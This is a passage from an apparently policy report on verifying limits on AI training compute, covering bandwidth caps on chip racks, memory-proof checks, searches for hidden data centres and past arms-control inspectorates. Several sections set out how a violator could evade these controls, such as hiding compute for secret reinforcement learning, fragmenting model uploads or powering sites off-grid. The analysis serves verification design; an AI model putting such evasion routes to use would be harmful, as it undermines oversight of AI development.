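The last column assumes that the two techniques work together at this scale without making training less effective, but the evidence for this is limited. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company developing such a system, notes that the largest published DiLoCo-style runs involved models of about 10 billion parameters. Still, a cap that seems to rule out ordinary training may do little to stop a developer who has time to adapt.

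Lucid Computing proposes making each group of chips too small to hold the model a violator wants to train. Each group would be a rack of 72 chips, sized to run a model with 6 trillion parameters, which the company takes as the current frontier. Training a model ten times larger would need about 480 TB of memory. A rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, so a single copy would have to span 36 racks. Those racks would have to exchange intermediate results throughout every training step, and DiLoCo does not reduce that traffic.

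A router would also send each incoming request to a random rack, so that a rack could not reliably reach the rack holding the next part of the model. Lucid Computing estimates that with a cap of 125 MB per second on each rack, training would need at least 350 times as many chip-hours. If the owner could choose which racks share a router, training might need only about 25 times as many. An AI system produced the underlying analysis, and the company had not built the design or tested it against attacks when it published the brief.

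The estimate does not cover models that fit inside one rack. By Lucid Computing's method of counting, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) takes about 5.4 TB of memory, which fits in one rack. At the speed the company assumes, that rack would reach the MIRI draft's low ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days without sending any updates to another rack. A cap on the links between racks could help keep developers from training models much larger than today's, but it could not enforce the MIRI ceiling.

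Smaller groups of chips would close this gap, but today's largest models need dozens of chips or more to serve customers. The parties therefore have to choose between groups that can run frontier models and groups too weak to train a forbidden model.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens the separation further because most of it is inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer updates the model using the useful ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* says that generating these attempts is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

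Clymer describes how a developer could exploit this if 5% of its compute were hidden:

1. The declared chips, 95% of the total, generate attempts while appearing to serve customers.
2. The most useful attempts leave as text, which fits under the cap.
3. The hidden chips use them to update the model.
4. The developer sends the new version back to the declared chips.

Sending the updated model back is the slowest part. If the model consists of separate 3 GB components, each on its own rack, sending one component at 100 KB per second takes over eight hours. Developers normally update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but Clymer believes they could tolerate the delay.

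Rerunning a sample of the outputs would make it harder to disguise the attempts as customer answers. But Clymer says existing prototypes let about 1% of the output deviate from the declared model. That could be enough, since the hidden chips could process only the best few percent of the attempts anyway. He therefore expects that a cap combined with the existing checks would hardly slow training.

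### Proof of memory and memory wipes

Clymer proposes three stronger measures and expects any one of them to make training impractical with current algorithms. The first is to reduce the share of output that can deviate to below 0.01%, down from 1%, which would leave the hidden chips too few attempts to learn from.

The second is proof of work or proof of memory. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared jobs, estimates how much calculation or memory all of them need, and compares this with what the servers have. Clymer wants the declared jobs to account for more than 95% of the servers' capacity, because the rest would then add little to what the developer could already do at its hidden site. Checking memory is promising because, by Lucid Computing's estimate, training a model takes six to ten times as much fast memory as running it.

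The third measure is to erase the servers' memory every few minutes, before a secret new version of the model can finish arriving. The servers then reload the approved model over a fast connection that the cap does not cover. The owner could prove the erasure by passing the random-data memory test that Cankaya suggests as an optional addition to network taps.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an attempt to do this. Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours even over a fast link, so the engineers had the machines generate the data from a short seed. Each piece depends on earlier ones, and a cheat who has deleted a piece needs at least 65,536 calculations to restore it. The processor could do only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for an answer, so a correct answer within that time shows that the piece was in memory.

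The engineers tested a server with H200 chips and estimate from the results that erasing one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them. Their test disk was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160 MB per second over a full terabyte. Keeping disks out of the capped groups would avoid this delay, and Amodo is considering designs that do so.

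Even without disks, a wipe takes 43 minutes, which is too long to repeat every few minutes. A wipe every eight hours would use about 9% of the chips' time and would interrupt a 3 GB upload at 100 KB per second just before it finished. That schedule would not stop a developer who managed to divide the model into smaller components. A secret model could also survive in any memory the wipe misses. Amodo expects the wipe to miss less than 1 GiB, but Clymer wants to rule out a hidden model of that size.

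Clymer originally wrote in the post that none of the three measures was obviously feasible at short notice. He later added that, after more thought and conversations, he considered them feasible and expected some prototypes within a few months. He said proof of memory and rerunning outputs would probably work. The revision includes no new test results, and Amodo's figures only partly support his new view, since they show that the method works but is still slow.

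Clymer expects that developers would need at least a year to get around one of these measures. Governments could use that time to prepare stronger security features in the chips themselves. This would give them about two years in all, much less than the five and a half to eight years that Aarne and colleagues' estimates imply for reliable counters in new chips. If powerful AI systems were already doing the research, Clymer thinks developers might need very little time.

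### What each control costs

A shutdown ends every service the chips provide. Lucid Computing values lost computing at $2–4 per chip-hour, so idling 100,000 chips costs about $5–10 million a day. Governments would also have to explain to the public why AI assistants had stopped working.

A cap keeps most of those services running. The verifier measures only how much data is sent, and the data can stay encrypted, so the owner reveals much less than under a full audit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple software limits in a few person-weeks. A version that a rival would trust also needs separate limiting devices, inspections for hidden cables and radios, and guards. Clymer thinks governments could securely remove the fast cables and install limiters with a year's notice.

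Developers would have to reorganise their services too. Under Lucid Computing's design, a model could no longer search the web or run code from inside its rack, so other computers would have to do these tasks and send back the results. Random routing could slow busy services, and scientific work such as weather simulation might need the links that inspectors had removed.

Parties could also use the two controls in sequence, keeping chips off until inspectors have checked the cables and limiters around them, then returning the chips to service one group at a time. Lucid Computing regards its cap as a first phase, with network taps and recomputation to follow. Until those methods work, parties that cannot tolerate secret reinforcement learning or training within a single rack would have to keep the chips off.

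## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

The controls described so far apply only to chips the verifier knows about, and even perfect monitoring of those chips would not reveal undeclared ones. If 1% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count were undeclared, that would be about 200,000 chips, or twenty sites of 10,000. Together, those sites could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

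*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways to hide undeclared chips at a declared data centre: among the declared servers, in areas that supposedly contain no chips, in secret rooms, or by moving them during an inspection to places the inspectors will not check again. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check a building's design and visit during construction, as they do for nuclear facilities, to make secret rooms harder to add. If the whole site is undeclared, the verifier first has to work out where to look.

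### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough chips to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide this into three sub-problems: ensuring that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, ensuring that all newly made chips go into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are outside monitoring. They ask whether each sub-problem stays solvable as the compute needed for a violation falls.

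At lower thresholds, monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but still works, because the verifier watches each chip individually and can have the power cut as a last resort. Tracking new chips also still works, because so few companies make the essential parts that governments could halt production at any factory they cannot track. A secret chip factory would become more feasible, but it would still be bigger and easier to spot than the data centres inspectors would then be looking for.

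The search for hidden chips fails at smaller sites, because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more ordinary buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first. They also find that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitored facilities than on the other two sub-problems. However, they do not recommend that researchers concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder.

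Their optimism about the first two sub-problems depends on shutting down data centres or stopping chip production as fallbacks, drastic steps that governments would be very reluctant to take. The analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics cards, and how two rivals would check each other's enforcement.

How small a hidden site the verifier has to find depends on the agreement's ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten list the ceilings in four draft agreements, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a violator with a year to spare would need:

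| Ceiling on a training run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the MIRI draft) | 79 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (one other draft) | 790 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two other drafts) | 79,000 | 100 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A verifier who could find every site above that size could enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP with some margin, but would have little chance of enforcing the MIRI ceiling against a patient violator. The margin also shrinks as training methods improve. At the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, just over two years from now 1,000 hidden chips could do what takes 10,000 today.

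### Satellite images

Cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database. Cooling is the most useful of the three for judging size, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it differs at smaller sites.

| H100s | Cooling equipment outside | How much it stands out |
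|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Clearly: the building needs only about 2,000 m², and just 3% of smaller US commercial buildings have cooling towers |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Little: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

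The 10 MW figure comes from a single test. In 2025 Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images, and it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be much lower than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

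It could also be higher for some buildings. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon isn't trying to hide these buildings. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a violator could accept the extra expense of using it.

False alarms matter as well as missed sites. For illustration, if a country has 500,000 large buildings and a program wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts would have to separate 500 false alarms from any real undeclared data centre.

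Analysts usually use other information to narrow the search. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity by counting and measuring its fans. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, which gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a site several times larger than declared, but not one with 10% more chips than declared.

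A secret site would not appear in newspapers or public permit databases. Public information is already poorer in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for known AI clusters there as lower bounds because coverage is limited and data on computing infrastructure are opaque. Chinese substations are also often inside buildings. Large Chinese sites can still be studied, however. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing power. That would be equivalent to about 78,000 H100s.

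Infrared images can reveal waste heat, and Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Aircraft and drones provide finer detail than satellites, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. Satellites need no permission, and a treaty could forbid interference with them. For an underground site, analysts might use seismic sensors to pick up vibrations from the cooling machinery. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are not suited to searching a whole country. Scher and Thiergart note that such methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

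### Electricity records

A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with a utility's records could list the customers with this pattern and compare them with the declared sites.

A list of electricity users drawing more than 10 MW would be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, though this is probably an undercount. The list would also include smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. A cryptocurrency mine would be a particularly good cover for an undeclared data centre, because it is also a building full of processors. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A site drawing only 100 kW, enough for about 80 H100s, would not stand out among millions of ordinary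 businesses.

Finding a hidden data centre through its electricity use works only if the utility cooperates, which is unlikely if the government owns the site. A violator can also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

Intercepting communications is even less promising. The heavy traffic in a training run stays on the site's internal network, and a violator can carry in the training data by hand and disconnect the site from the internet.

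### What the chip accounts can show

A verifier can subtract the chips it can account for from the number made, instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten make this calculation with Epoch AI's figures.

| Chips | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
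| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

The facilities Epoch AI had identified at that point held about 15% of the total, or 3 million chips. Most of the chips therefore had a known owner but no known location.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think hiding even 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult, though they cannot rule it out.

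An unknown owner is not evidence that a chip is being hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. CoreWeave, a well-known cloud company with 850 MW of data centres, is in this group. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the vendor delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some chips have no address because they have not been installed yet.

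Epoch AI's newer figures support this innocent explanation. Its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, at 86 sites, by September 2026, and an estimated 46% on 3 December. It now lists 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The share of capacity located has roughly tripled since Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15%, largely because researchers looked for more sites. But the 90% confidence interval for the 46% estimate runs from 30% to 79%, so the database may still be missing between 21% and 70% of the world's capacity.

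The accounts are also much too imprecise to reveal a missing 1%. The figure of 15.7 million chips is an estimate rather than a count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes how researchers start from Nvidia's revenue, estimate each customer's share from analysts' reports, and convert that share into a number of chips. They attribute about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft. If the true share were 20%, the error would be nearly as large as the hidden stock the verifier is trying to rule out.

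The unit is also uncertain. Epoch AI usually adds up computing power in H100-equivalents, and the 20.2 million probably refers to these rather than to individual chips. H100-equivalents are more useful for judging what a hidden site could do, but inspectors can't count them directly as they can chips.

A verifier with access to the manufacturers' serial numbers and delivery records could be far better than outside researchers at finding undeclared chips, at least those that have not changed hands since delivery.

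### Customs records and money

Chip smuggling into China tests how well investigators can find chips that someone wanted to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, or enough for 66 sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s each. These chips may well be in ordinary commercial use.

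Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first method adds up reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second estimates the size of the Chinese black market from the number of sellers and their typical sales.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the reported total of 282,000, and the rest add up to only about 30,000. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. Dividing the reported total by those rates gives a range of 350,000 to 2.8 million, before any reduction for false allegations.

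Matching records can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it, as in the Megaspeed case. According to the Bloomberg report that Epoch AI relies on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a strong reason to ask questions, but it does not show where the chips are or prove that they went to China.

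Customs offices can also compare records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as the two countries classifying the same goods differently, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

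Purchases inside a country rarely appear in customs data. C4ADS (2026) instead searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, bundled into larger contracts, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. A military programme would have even less reason than a university to publish its contracts.

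Financial investigators could instead trace spending on data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers of servers, chillers and transformers what they sold and to whom. Company registers can then reveal who controls a buyer, although C4ADS's work on Megaspeed identified a network of owners and concluded only that they "may have ties" to China. A government can also hide $380 million in its defence budget more easily than a company can hide it from its auditors.

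### Whistleblowers and other human sources

People can reveal things that images and accounts often don't, such as the address of a hidden site or the purpose of an unremarkable building. Scher and Thiergart say these sources include spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials, and expect them to be usable in less than a year.

The chance that someone reports an undeclared site grows with the number of people who know about it. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year (an illustrative figure), the chance of exposure within the year is 87% for a site known to 200 people and 18% for one known to 20. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people. Builders, electricians and truck drivers may count among those who know, as well as engineers, but only if they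 understand what they have seen.

Wasil and colleagues recommend international cooperation to protect whistleblowers across borders. A national law offers little protection to someone who reports a secret project run by their own government. They would need to reach the inspectorate through a channel the government does not control, and would probably need somewhere safe to live afterwards with their family. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest incentives for reporting, which could mean paying for tips that lead inspectors to hidden chips.

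The witness behind a tip may be mistaken, and a rival government could invent a witness to get inspectors into a military base. The verifier would therefore have to check the story against other evidence and then request a challenge inspection.

### Why several methods do better than one

Each method has different blind spots, so a site that escapes one may be caught by another. Suppose that satellite images have a 50% chance of revealing a certain hidden site, electricity records 40% and human sources 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

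1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 79%.

Findings from one method can also guide the use of another. A customs discrepancy can point to a company, the company's land purchases can narrow the search to a district, and satellite images can then point to a building. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open sources to work best when inspectors can visit the suspect sites. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan its nuclear inspections.

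Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent. That is reasonable for a site nobody is trying to hide, but a determined government would choose a site that defeats several methods. If it put the chips under a military base with its own power plant and hired staff who already had security clearances, satellite images would show little, the grid operator would have no records and few employees would talk. If each method had a 10% chance of success, the combined chance would fall from 79% to 27%.

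Records can share errors too. Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates, with middle values of 530,000 and 700,000, overlap considerably, but they may not be independent. Some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, once when they left a supplier and again when a reporter found them on sale in China. Epoch AI's figures for chip ownership also build on its figures for chip sales, so an error in the sales figures affects both.

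Verifiers should test their methods against the kind of site a careful violator would build. A government could, for example, hide a test site in its own territory and ask its analysts to find it.

### How delay adds to the search

A register can follow new chips from the factory, but the verifier has to use the methods above to find chips sold earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues and older chips stay in use, starting the register a year later would make the untracked stock about 2.5 times as large. If the verifier then failed to find 1% of that stock, the missing chips would be equivalent to 500,000 H100s instead of 200,000.

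The count of 20.2 million is becoming outdated. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. Most of these should be easy to trace because they go to few buyers, but other new chips pass through many intermediaries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% is in other countries, some of which might not join an agreement.

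Before they sign an agreement, governments could make undeclared chips easier to find by requiring chipmakers, server assemblers and resellers to preserve their sales records. Those records become harder to use as chips are resold and companies close.

Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would not help much. At the failure rate observed at the American supercomputing centre, a secret site with 10,000 H100s would lose only about 45 a year, and better training methods would more than make up for the loss.

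## How soon past arms-control inspectors began work

Untracked chips accumulate while inspections are delayed, so a compute agreement would need its inspectors early. In eight arms-control cases since the 1950s, the wait from signature or mandate to the first inspection ranged from nine days to more than five years. Inspectors in a ninth case, the treaty banning nuclear tests, still have no right to visit a suspected site 30 years after states began signing it.

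An arms-control body can take months or years after its founding to begin verification. The IAEA was founded in July 1957, but it adopted its first inspection rules only in 1961 and made its first inspection, at a small research reactor in Norway, in 1962. States set up a preparatory commission for the OPCW on the day the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and inspectors first went out more than four years later. The agency the United States created for its 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union started much faster, but it still had staff for nearly five months before it could enter a Soviet base.

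### Nine starts compared

The last column counts from signature or, for the UN missions, from the Security Council resolution that sent the inspectors in.

| Case | Signature or mandate | Entry into force | First inspection | Initial declarations checked | Wait for first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 1962 | Separately for each state | Over 5 years |
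| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 1 July 1988 | 29 August 1988 | 7 months |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1991 | 3 April 1991 | April 1991, when Iraq accepted the terms | 15 May 1991 | Still in dispute when inspectors left in 1998 | 6 weeks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | June 1997 | Incomplete at the end of 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| Nuclear test ban | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | None | None | Still waiting |
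| UN inspections in Iraq, 2002 | 8 November 2002 | Binding at once | 27 November 2002 | Unfinished when inspectors left in March 2003 | 19 days |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 13 April 2011 | No single campaign | 12 months |
| OPCW mission to Syria | 27 September 2013 | 14 October 2013 | By 6 October 2013 | 21 of 23 sites by the end of October 2013 | 9 days |
| Interim Iran deal | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 | 20 January 2014 | Relied on existing IAEA accounts | 8 weeks |

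Inspections began 30 days after entry into force under the INF Treaty, about five weeks after under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 67 days after under New START. Most of the wait for inspections came before entry into force. Governments used that time to prepare in all three cases, so these intervals do not measure how long it takes to build an inspectorate.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also built on earlier treaties, under which the two countries had been inspecting each other's missiles since 1988. According to a fact sheet republished by Defence IQ, they exchanged lists of sites and site diagrams in May 2010, a month after signing and nine months before the treaty took effect. Once in force, the treaty allowed 60 days for detailed planning and exhibitions of weapons. Russia used that period to show its RS-24 missile, which American inspectors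 had never examined, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview*. The first American team arrived in Russia a week after inspections became legal, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

The 19-day figure for Iraq in 2002 is misleading because the Security Council had already created the inspection body, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors for almost three years, and UNMOVIC used that time to recruit and train them. It reached its first site about 35 months after it was founded.

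The interim Iran deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for partial sanctions relief, needed no new inspectorate. IAEA inspectors already visited Iran's enrichment plants under an older agreement, so they could confirm Iran's first steps on the day the deal took effect. The main change was more frequent visits.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States built an inspectorate for it in a few months, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

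On 1 December 1987, a week before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the White House issued guidelines for a new inspection organisation. On 8 February 1988, the 40 service members and two civilians who made up the On-Site Inspection Agency reported to a vacant office in Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Months, Intense Preparations*. Some experts expected the Senate to approve the treaty quickly enough for inspections to start on 1 May.

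The agency's director, General Lajoie, had no time to write detailed guidance or design a full training programme, so he interviewed and chose each of the first 20 team leaders himself and relied on their judgement. Most had at least 15 years of service and spoke Russian. By mid-March the agency had identified its 200 inspectors, mostly officers, linguists and missile specialists already in the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency* reports that the agency was seriously short of support staff and that people routinely worked 60 to 70 hours a week.

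The treaty's inspection protocol, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, had settled most of what these people would do:

- Within a day of entry into force, each side handed over its list of proposed inspectors. The other side had 20 days to respond to the names and 30 days to issue visas.
- A team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport and named the site it wanted to see only after landing.
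- The host had nine hours to get the team there.
- The team then had 24 hours to inspect, or up to 32 if the host agreed.

The month between entry into force and the first inspection was therefore mostly time for vetting people and issuing papers.

Negotiators had deliberately left practical matters out of the treaty. American and Soviet officials settled more than a hundred of them in three week-long meetings between March and May 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint U.S./Soviet Technical Talks*. They agreed on how inspectors' aircraft would refuel and which measuring equipment the teams would carry, and they allowed inspectors to bring a notebook, a flashlight and a compass. The two governments also disagreed about the meaning of some parts of the treaty. Their foreign ministers had to step in, and the Senate put off its final debate until the two sides had exchanged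 notes on nine points.

Meanwhile, the agency held mock inspections at all 31 American sites. Its staff played Soviet inspectors, spoke Russian and worked from the treaty's site diagrams. Two colonels had recommended postponing the mock inspections because several team leaders were unavailable and the logistics were not ready, but Lajoie overruled them because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. One escort officer, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*, thought the exercises were among the wisest things the agency did, because its people could make their mistakes before the Soviet teams arrived. The Soviet Union also held rehearsals.

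The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May, and it entered into force on 1 June, when the two sides exchanged updated data. The United States declared 2,332 missiles, launchers and other items at 31 sites, and the Soviet Union declared 5,439 at 130 sites. Inspectors arrived on 1 July, and both countries had finished the baseline inspections by 29 August. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 baseline inspections in those eight weeks, plus 16 inspections of sites the Soviet Union had declared free of missiles. The total of 130 matches the number of sites the Soviet Union had declared.

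The inspectors' task was simple, which helped them start work sooner. They counted missiles, measured them and looked at them from outside. A photograph in an On-Site Inspection Agency brochure shows their equipment: scales, measuring tapes, a rod, a camera and a first-aid kit. Because the treaty required both sides to destroy every missile of the banned types, inspectors never had to judge what a missile was for. Counting AI chips could be almost as simple, but judging how they are used would be harder.

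Monitoring equipment took longer to put in place than inspectors did. American inspectors began watching the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk on 2 July, a day after the first inspectors arrived. The treaty text, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gave the host six months to make a permanent monitoring system possible there.

### The OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force only 180 days after its 65th ratification. It opened for signature in January 1993 and could not take effect before January 1995, as the OPCW's spokesman explained in an interview published by the Stanley Center. Hungary provided the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996.

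In the meantime, according to the OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), the commission drafted staff and financial rules, designed a secure computer network for confidential declarations, opened a laboratory and bought about 15,000 pieces of equipment. It had 162 member states and took every decision by consensus. In December 1993 it already expected difficulties with equipment, the laboratory and recruiting inspectors.

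However, the commission put off hiring its inspectors until a second phase, tied to the 65th ratification, so that members would not pay for idle staff. Once Hungary had ratified, 148 trainees started in January 1997, and the first inspections took place in June. The first inspection came about seven months after the decision to expand, the same interval as between signature and first inspection under the INF Treaty. The OPCW's seven months followed almost four years of work on rules and equipment, however, so a new body could not count on starting inspections as quickly.

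Even then, the organisation was not fully ready. Less than three weeks before entry into force, it had filled 175 of its 229 authorised posts. Ninety-seven member states still owed 11.3 million guilders towards a second-phase budget of 30.4 million, and the permanent headquarters was still under construction. In *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kisselev, a Russian diplomat in The Hague at the time, blamed "less than perfect" starting conditions partly on the commission's failure to solve problems left over from the negotiations.

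The greater difficulty was that many states did not fully declare what they had, or did so late. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 31 of the 87 states that owed a declaration within 30 days met the deadline. By the end of 1997, eight months after the Convention took effect, 73 of the 105 members had submitted one, and many of the declarations were incomplete. Without complete declarations from every member, the OPCW could not establish a complete baseline, however many inspectors it trained.

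OPCW inspectors made 125 inspections in 22 countries by the end of 1997. They spent more than three-quarters of their working days in the United States, where teams stayed at the plants that were destroying chemical weapons. Some of those inspectors might otherwise have been checking declarations elsewhere. The OPCW planned to train about 90 more inspectors in 1998, bringing the total to over 200, according to the United Nations' *OPCW Press Conference* (1997). Kelle (1998), in *CWC Update*, expected about 250 inspections in 1998.

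### The mission to Syria

Sixteen years later, the OPCW started work within days in Syria, which was at war. A sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 had killed hundreds of people, and the United States was threatening air strikes. Syria announced on 12 September that it would join the convention, and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for removing its chemical weapons. The OPCW's executive council approved an accelerated timetable on 27 September, and the Security Council made it binding the same day.

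The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. By 6 October, Syrian personnel were destroying equipment under their supervision, a week before the convention formally entered into force for Syria. By the end of the month, they had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared, and the other two were too dangerous to reach.

The OPCW could send a team to Syria in nine days because it already had trained inspectors, tested equipment and a laboratory network, and because Syria had supplied a list of its sites before the team left. The UN provided security and transport. The nine days do not include the time taken to build the inspectorate, work that governments had begun in 1993.

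Despite the mission's speed, Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW was still trying to resolve the gaps a decade after the mission began. The declared weapons had left the country by June 2014, according to the Indian research group SSPC, but a UN and OPCW investigation later found that the Syrian military had dropped chemical weapons on the town of Talmenes that April, while the removal was under way. The chemical was chlorine, which has many industrial uses and was not part of the stockpile the mission removed.

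### The test-ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them had not when Baker wrote *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The treaty organisation (CTBTO) exists only as a preparatory commission, which signatories set up in November 1996.

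They nevertheless paid it to build the monitoring network. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the planned size at 337 facilities, and Baker counts about 300 sensor stations. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. The commission began sending data to signatories on a trial basis in 2000. More than 20 of the seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, although the network was still far from complete.

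Part of the verification system was working within about four years of signature, and it detected a real test within ten, although the treaty was not in force. Several things made this easier than inspection. Each station is on the territory of a state that agreed to host it. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so nobody has to enter the testing country to record it. Seismologists from many countries had also been practising data exchange since the 1980s.

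Inspectors have no right to visit the site of a suspicious explosion until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force, though they have rehearsed on-site inspections in large field exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. If an underground test leaks no radioactive gas, the sensors may locate the explosion without proving that it was nuclear.

States could likewise begin some monitoring, such as satellite surveys and collecting sales records, before a compute agreement took effect. But a training run produces no signal that a foreign station can detect from thousands of kilometres away, so an early network of monitoring equipment would cover only the data centres whose operators and governments volunteered.

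### What separated fast starts from slow ones

Nine cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, particularly since the fast starts had several advantages at once.

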